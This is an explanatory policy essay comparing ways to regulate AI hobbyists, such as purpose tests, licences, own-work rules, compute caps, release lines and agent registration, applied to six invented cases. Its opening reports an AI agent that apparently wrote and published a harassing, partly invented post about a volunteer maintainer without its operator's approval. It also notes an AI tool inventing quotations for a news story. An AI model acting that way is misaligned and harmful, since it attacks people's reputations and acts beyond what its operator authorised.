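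Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval. He puts 20 percent on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5 percent on a human having pretended to be an agent. The speed of the posts and the round-the-clock activity fit the first explanation, but nobody can verify the operator's story, and the personality file could be invented. Shambaugh argues that it matters little which explanation is true, since this kind of harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. It would matter more in court, because many harassment laws require intent.

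A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway. Most of the post was opinion about Shambaugh's motives, and American defamation law generally protects opinion, though it might not protect the invented details. He would first have needed a court order for account records, which might have led only to an email address created for the agent. GitHub's terms require a human to take responsibility for an automated account but don't require that person's name to be public. Amateur radio operators, by contrast, must send a call sign that anyone can look up.

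Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, because he understood agents and had time to publish a reply almost at once. Even so, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the episode with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica admitted the error and the reporter apologized. Shambaugh contrasts this with the agent, whose operator had no public reputation to protect. He wants rules that identify agents, make their owners traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this.

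The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, now lists the episode. One case doesn't show that such attacks are common. But Shambaugh estimates that hundreds of thousands of personal computers have the software, and someone with less technical knowledge might never learn that an agent wrote a post like this.

### Duties for modifiers, developers or hosts

Williams and colleagues set out three ways a government could handle people who modify models. It could require modifiers to take steps such as testing for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. It could instead require the original developer to guard against harmful modifications. Or it could pass no new rules, clarify how ordinary liability law applies, and publish voluntary guidance.

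Direct duties would apply to the person who made the risky change, but a rule for everyone would cover the sea-story author as well as the uploader of 975 models of real people. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit such duties to modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Computing power is a poor way to identify these modifiers. In research they cite, fine-tuning typically cost less than one percent as much as the original training, and most of the techniques studied for improving a finished model helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

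Duties on original developers are easier to enforce, since there are few such companies and they can afford the work. Public agencies can also test a base model once, before thousands of people modify it. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But a regulator with powers only over developers can't do much about someone who gets around a developer's safeguards.

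Relying on existing liability law puts almost no burden on careful hobbyists. But it does little for victims who can't find the person responsible, as in the matplotlib episode, or who find that the person can't pay.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both groups, some duties on original developers, and targeted duties on modifiers if those measures prove insufficient. This seems reasonable for accidental harm, where a hobbyist may not know that a change has made a model worse. It fits the deepfake models less well, because their makers know what they are making. Criminal law and hosting sites are better suited to that problem. Sites can check uploads as they arrive and close repeat offenders' accounts without testing what every model can do.

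Agents fit the three options awkwardly. Williams and colleagues count changes to a model's instructions, and software that turns it into an agent, as modifications. By that definition, the person behind MJ Rathbun was a downstream developer, as is nearly anyone who sets up a personal agent and writes it a page of instructions. It would be absurd to impose testing duties on a group that large. A duty to label the agent and provide a working way to contact its owner would be much lighter, and it would have let Shambaugh ask on the first day for the post to be taken down.

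## Six ways to draw an AI hobbyist exemption, tried on the same six people

A legislature that wanted an amateur exemption for AI could copy one from radio, aviation, drones or rocketry. It could also follow Europe's drone rules and have hardly any. The options are easier to compare when they apply to particular people, so consider six invented cases:

- Anna fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on sea stories at home and keeps the result.
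- Ben makes a similar model and uploads it to Hugging Face for free.
- Clara uploads a new one every month, and her fans donate about €300 a month.
- Dan has never trained a model. He runs an AI agent overnight, with its own email and code-hosting accounts, on a page of instructions he wrote himself.
- Eider is a volunteer group that trains a new model from scratch on 1,000 donated home computers. If each delivers 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, six months of training comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
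- Fathom is a software company that takes the same base model as Anna and trains it much further, using 3 × 10²³ FLOP and about $830,000 of rented computing. An employee uploads the result from a personal account as a "weekend project," so that Fathom doesn't have to publish a copyright policy or a summary of its data.

A good exemption would presumably leave Anna alone and not let Fathom hide behind its employee. Reasonable people could disagree about the other four.

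### Why they do it

A purpose test like the one for American drone pilots would exempt people who work on AI for recreation and not for pay. Anna, Ben and Dan pass, although Dan's agent, which he runs out of curiosity, is the most likely of the six projects to bother a stranger. Eider passes if its donors only want to help, but its exemption would be doubtful if a chip company lent it machines in return for publicity.

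Clara's donations come to €3,600 a year, which could be gifts or income from a very small business. A fixed limit of, say, €5,000 a year would settle her case. The limit would be arbitrary, but a regulator could check her donation records against it without guessing her motives.

Fathom fails the test but is hard to catch. Anyone with a receiver can hear a taxi company using amateur radio frequencies, but a file of weights doesn't show who paid for it. The best clue is the cost, since few people spend $830,000 on a hobby. To prove who paid, an investigator would need cloud invoices, payroll records or information from a colleague.

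Williams and colleagues worry about a similar trick, in which a company sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent from doing. They suggest holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the work, even if someone else carries it out. Fathom would then be responsible for its employee's upload, but only after somebody had discovered the arrangement.

The best argument for a purpose test is that it keeps businesses from moving into the exempt group, the danger Kaplow describes. But a stranger suffers the same harm whether or not anyone was paid, and a purpose test would probably have exempted most of the people who uploaded celebrity image models to Civitai. That seems reason enough not to rely on purpose alone.

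### A license to use AI

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal from participants in an AI safety course, would make users of advanced AI pass a test. They would study online for five to twelve hours, prove their identity and receive a cheap, permanent license. An international standards body such as ISO would decide what they had to learn, and independent organizations audited by governments would issue the licenses. Companies that offer advanced AI would have to check that every user had one. The proposal leaves out the background checks that Swiss gun owners must pass, because these would slow its adoption.

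The proposal suggests defining advanced AI by the EU AI Act's high-risk category. That definition would probably exclude all six cases, since neither a sea-story model nor a personal email agent is high-risk. To cover them, a legislature would have to require a license for fine-tuning a model or running an agent.

A licensing exemption would need someone to check the licenses. Hugging Face could ask Ben and Clara for theirs, and a company that sold Dan access to a model could ask him for his. Nobody would be in a position to ask Anna, who uses a file on her own computer. Rocket clubs can enforce their certificates because members need one to buy a high-power motor, but anyone can copy model weights for free. Eider could name a licensed coordinator, much as a radio station has a control operator. Fathom's employee could pass the test in a weekend, and the license would make the upload look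 more respectable.

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler raises two objections to licensing AI. Wheeler chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million radio licenses, including those of amateurs. His first objection is that a license is an act of exclusion. His second draws on broadcasting, where licenses carried conditions meant to promote competition and fairness, but license holders gained economic power, turned it into political power, and got many of those conditions weakened or removed.

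This objection doesn't apply well to amateurs. Wheeler was responding to a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to license developers of the most capable models. A cheap exam open to everyone would not create a monopoly.

The other objection is that open-weight models make "pirate AI" easy, just as cheap transmitters make pirate radio easy. The FCC once shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. This comparison probably understates the problem. A pirate station has to transmit to be of any use, so the FCC can find it with direction-finding vehicles, but a model running on a home PC gives off no signal to trace.

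Supporters of licensing can point to gun-law research, cited in the proposal, that concludes rules about who may have a gun work better than rules about which guns are legal. A register of license holders would also help investigators after something went wrong. But gun laws depend partly on sellers who check their customers, and open-weight models mostly have no such sellers.

The exam would also take up 65 to 156 million hours if all 13 million Hugging Face users had to study for five to twelve hours each, and most of them would never publish a model that many people used. An exam would be easier to justify for activities where ignorance is the main danger. The person whose agent attacked a matplotlib volunteer could presumably have passed, since the problem seems to have been a lack of supervision of the agent more than a lack of knowledge.

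### Who did the work

Homebuilt planes qualify for lighter rules if amateurs did more than half the building. Applied to the computing used in training, that test gives strange results. The original developer of the 8-billion-parameter model used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Anna added about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, so her share is roughly two millionths. Ben's and Clara's shares are about as small, Dan did no training, and Fathom did 29 percent of the total, so they would all fail. Only Eider, which did all its own training, would pass, although its model is the only one of the five that no other developer has examined.

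The EU's one-third rule for modified models produces nearly the opposite result. Anna, Ben and Clara are far below the threshold, so they have no duties as providers. Fathom used 42 percent as much computing as the original developer, so the Commission would treat it as the provider of a new model. Eider isn't modifying anyone's model, and it has a provider's duties from the start if its release counts as commercial.

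Both rules suit their purposes. American aviation law requires planes to be certified by default, and the 51 percent rule determines who is exempt. It has to exclude manufacturers who would like to sell nearly finished planes as kits. Requiring people to do most of the work also limits how many planes they can supply, since building one can take years.

The Commission starts from a model that already has a responsible developer. Slight changes leave most of that developer's documentation accurate, but heavy retraining produces a model that the original developer can no longer describe.

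Aviation also has a rule that works like the EU's. Williams and colleagues describe the supplemental type certificate, which a company needs before it modifies an already certified plane, for instance by fitting new wingtips to save fuel. The company must test the change and show that the whole aircraft is still safe. Minor changes get lighter treatment, while a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. Unlike the 51 percent rule, which concerns whether the builder is an amateur, the supplemental certificate concerns whether the plane is still the one regulators approved.

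For AI, knowing whether the product has changed is more useful than knowing who did the work. Copying a finished model takes no labor, so Eider's volunteers could do all the work themselves and still supply a million people.

There is still a decent argument for the aviation approach, which is that people who build something themselves usually understand it better. Eider's volunteers know what data they trained on, while Anna can't inspect the data behind the model she downloaded. That knowledge would help Eider write accurate documentation, but it wouldn't tell the group what its model could be used for.

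Compliance is hard to prove under both versions. A homebuilder keeps photographs and a log, and an inspector can look inside the finished plane, but a training log is a text file that anyone can edit. A cloud company's invoices are harder to fake. Fathom could also avoid the EU rule without faking its records by stopping at 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit, and would give up less than a quarter of its planned training. Williams and colleagues expect people to stop just short of such thresholds.

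### How big it is

The American frontier laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP and would cover none of the six cases. Some proposed international agreements have much lower limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement. A more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

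*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data-center chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

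The limits are partly meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so Scher and colleagues argue that nobody would reach it by accident, and very few individuals own that many H100s. Anna's fine-tuning uses about 1/7,000 of the limit, and her gaming card would need about eight years to reach it.

The draft would count Eider's 1,000 home computers as one cluster, because it groups chips that people network to work together, even if they are in different homes. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so Eider's computers are worth roughly 100 to 330 H100s. Inspectors can't attend a training run in 1,000 homes, so Eider would have to move to a data center or stop. The draft would also restrict research on decentralized training, which the project depends on.

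Fathom's run is above the limit for further training, and it wouldn't matter whose account published the model. Intentions wouldn't matter either, because the draft presumes that unauthorized development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

The draft could also affect people who only run models. Its limit covers memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are about 1,500 gigabytes even when compressed. A wealthy hobbyist who bought enough graphics cards to run it at home would have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely.

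A size threshold has the advantage of applying to physical objects. A few companies make the chips, sellers keep records, and large clusters use a lot of power. Someone could still try to evade the limit by splitting a cluster or moving chips between sites. The draft prohibits both, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

The limits would also get out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 H100s to about 0.2 after four years, which is at most two home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose restricting research that reduces the computing needed for training.

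People who share MIRI's view of the danger may find that acceptable. Everyone else would be accepting a very large restriction on research to get a stable line around hobbyists. The threshold also doesn't address Dan, who hasn't trained anything, or a deepfake adapter that takes 15 minutes to make.

### When it leaves the house

With a release line, the law would apply once someone supplied a model to others. Anna would have no duties because she keeps hers to herself. Ben, Clara, Eider and Fathom would all have the same duties from the day they upload, which would remove Fathom's reason for using an employee's account.

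A public upload leaves unusually good evidence. It shows the file, the date and the account, and often the base model, although the account name may be a pseudonym. This is the nearest AI equivalent of a radio signal that anyone can hear. The hosting site can also block uploads, as Civitai did when people tried to upload models for making child abuse images.

People could avoid the line by sharing models in private chat groups, or by publishing the training data and a script so that each user could train their own copy, much as AndroidAPS users compile their own insulin controllers. Williams and colleagues warn that rules aimed at some kinds of release may make other kinds more common.

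The strongest argument for a release line is that uploading is the last point when a check can do much good, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. Critics can fairly object that Ben would have the same paperwork as Fathom for a model that perhaps 40 people download. A law could wait until a model reached 200 downloads, but by then 200 strangers would have copies. That threshold would exempt around half of the models on Hugging Face by the site's own count, and more by theCUBE Research's.

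Keeping the duty small seems better. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from EU food law, which requires a business to be able to identify who supplied a product to it and whom it supplied. Ben could easily name his base model and describe his changes, but he couldn't name the people who downloaded the result. Only the site could record who they were, and it would have to end anonymous downloads to do so.

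Dan again stays exempt because he doesn't publish a model. But running an agent with an email account affects strangers, as operating an antenna or an aircraft does. A release line would subject Dan to the rules only if the law also treated letting an agent interact with strangers as a kind of release.

### No amateur category

Europe mostly regulates drones by weight and by distance from other people, regardless of who is flying. Wheeler recommends a similar approach for AI, with standards that apply to everyone and cover a product's effects. The FCC already does this with electronics. Even Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet its standards for radio signals, regardless of how the toy worked inside.

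Williams and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme for people who modify models. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated. The person would have duties if they knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe their change could create an unacceptable risk. These might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of computing power. They would have to register and show either that the risk hadn't risen too far or that they had dealt with it.

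If regulators considered Anna's base model too weak to need rules, Anna, Ben, Clara and Fathom would have no duties. Fathom would gain nothing by hiding, and exempting it might be right, since its model would be no more dangerous than the same model from a hobbyist. Eider has built a new model, so regulators might want some testing before its release. Dan would probably have to label his agent, because it contacts people who haven't agreed to deal with it.

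Risk is much harder to see in a model than in a drone. A police officer can judge a drone's size and its distance from a crowd, but has to test a model to learn what it can do. Williams and colleagues consider measured ability a good guide to some risks, but nobody can measure it until the modification is finished. A rule based on what people know about their models also gives them a reason to avoid testing. Fathom could skip the tests and truthfully report that it had no cause for concern.

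Defenders of this approach argue simply that an injured bystander doesn't care whether an amateur caused the injury. The best reply is that tests cost the same whoever orders them, as in Bradford's model. Europe can free its lightest drones from most rules because a 249-gram aircraft can do only limited damage. Low computing power doesn't limit harm in the same way, because the adapters used for sexual deepfakes are tiny.

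### Registering Dan's agent

Dan is exempt under most of these designs because they depend on money, training or publication. Several people have proposed covering agents like his by identifying the agents.

Estonia has gone furthest toward a law. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on November 12, 2026, that would let people register an "agent code" linking them to software that acts for them. Authorities could use the register to check whom an agent was working for, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The government had planned to include companies and allow several agents per person, but the scheme would start with individuals only, limited to one agent each. Experts warned that it could create security risks and miss its goals.

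A limit of one agent per person would be awkward for hobbyists who run several. A bigger weakness is that registration under the bill, as described, is voluntary. Dan might register out of courtesy, but someone who wanted to stay anonymous wouldn't. Registration would matter more if websites began turning away agents without a code.

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms and create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the draft's duties apply to entities that "operate or offer" agents, and that these entities would have to keep real-time records of what the agents did. CyberScoop reports that providers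 would also have to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

Dan operates an agent, so the wording might include him. But the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would require providers to register before their agents use the special access that platforms would have to provide. An agent that logged in with an ordinary username and password might never need that access. If Dan did register, the commission could let him vouch for himself.

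The draft also provides for independent bodies to vet agents, and their certification would create a presumption that a provider was following the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Such bodies could do for agents what rocket clubs do for high-power motors, if any were willing to work with individuals. Fines would worry Dan less, because they can rise with the number of users and he has only one.

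Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a registration system for AI agents modeled on company registration. At the basic level, an agent would get a unique identifier, and the law would offer limited liability as an incentive to register, which courts could set aside in cases of abuse. This might attract careful hobbyists who fear a lawsuit, but it could also leave a victim able to identify the owner but recover little money.

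A registry also needs a technical system. Drake has proposed one modeled on internet domain names, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Registrars would verify the hardware behind an agent and issue a digital token that email services and websites could check. That version expired on October 31, 2026.

The best argument against heavy registration comes from *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025), which argues that people should control their own agents because control by large platforms would lead to more surveillance and lock-in. Rules that only companies could afford to follow would push Dan toward a platform's agent. The paper also calls for open safety standards, so its argument doesn't rule out a light duty to identify an agent.

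Such a duty might depend on whether a person is supervising the agent. Amateur radio makes a similar distinction, placing limits on stations under automatic control that don't apply when a person is at the controls. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, some agents pause for approval before each action while others run entire workflows unsupervised. A law could leave supervised agents alone and require unattended ones to identify themselves to strangers and give a working contact address.

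Recipients would supply the evidence, as listeners do in radio. They would often fail to notice an unlabeled agent that wrote like a person, so the rule would work best on people who meant no harm and hadn't thought about it.

### The six designs side by side

The table gives two versions of the own-work test because they produce very different results. The license row assumes a law broad enough to cover fine-tuning and agents, and the size row uses MIRI's draft limits.

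| Design | Anna keeps her model | Ben uploads for free | Clara takes donations | Dan runs an agent | Eider trains with volunteers | Fathom uses an employee's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear without a fixed limit | Exempt | Exempt unless a sponsor gets something back | Not exempt, but looks it |
| Exam and license | Needs one, but nobody can check | Needs one; the site can check | Needs one; the site can check | Needs one; only companies he deals with can check | Coordinator needs one | Employee passes easily |
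| Own-work test, as for homebuilt planes | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Own-work test, as in the EU | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties | Duties if the release is commercial | Duties, unless it trains a little less |
| Size threshold | Free | Free | Free | Free | Must move to a data center or stop | Prohibited |
| Release line | Free | Small duties | Small duties | Free, unless contacting strangers counts as release | Small duties | Small duties, whoever uploads |
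| Risk alone | Free | Free | Free | Must label the agent | Some testing before release | Free if the model is weak |
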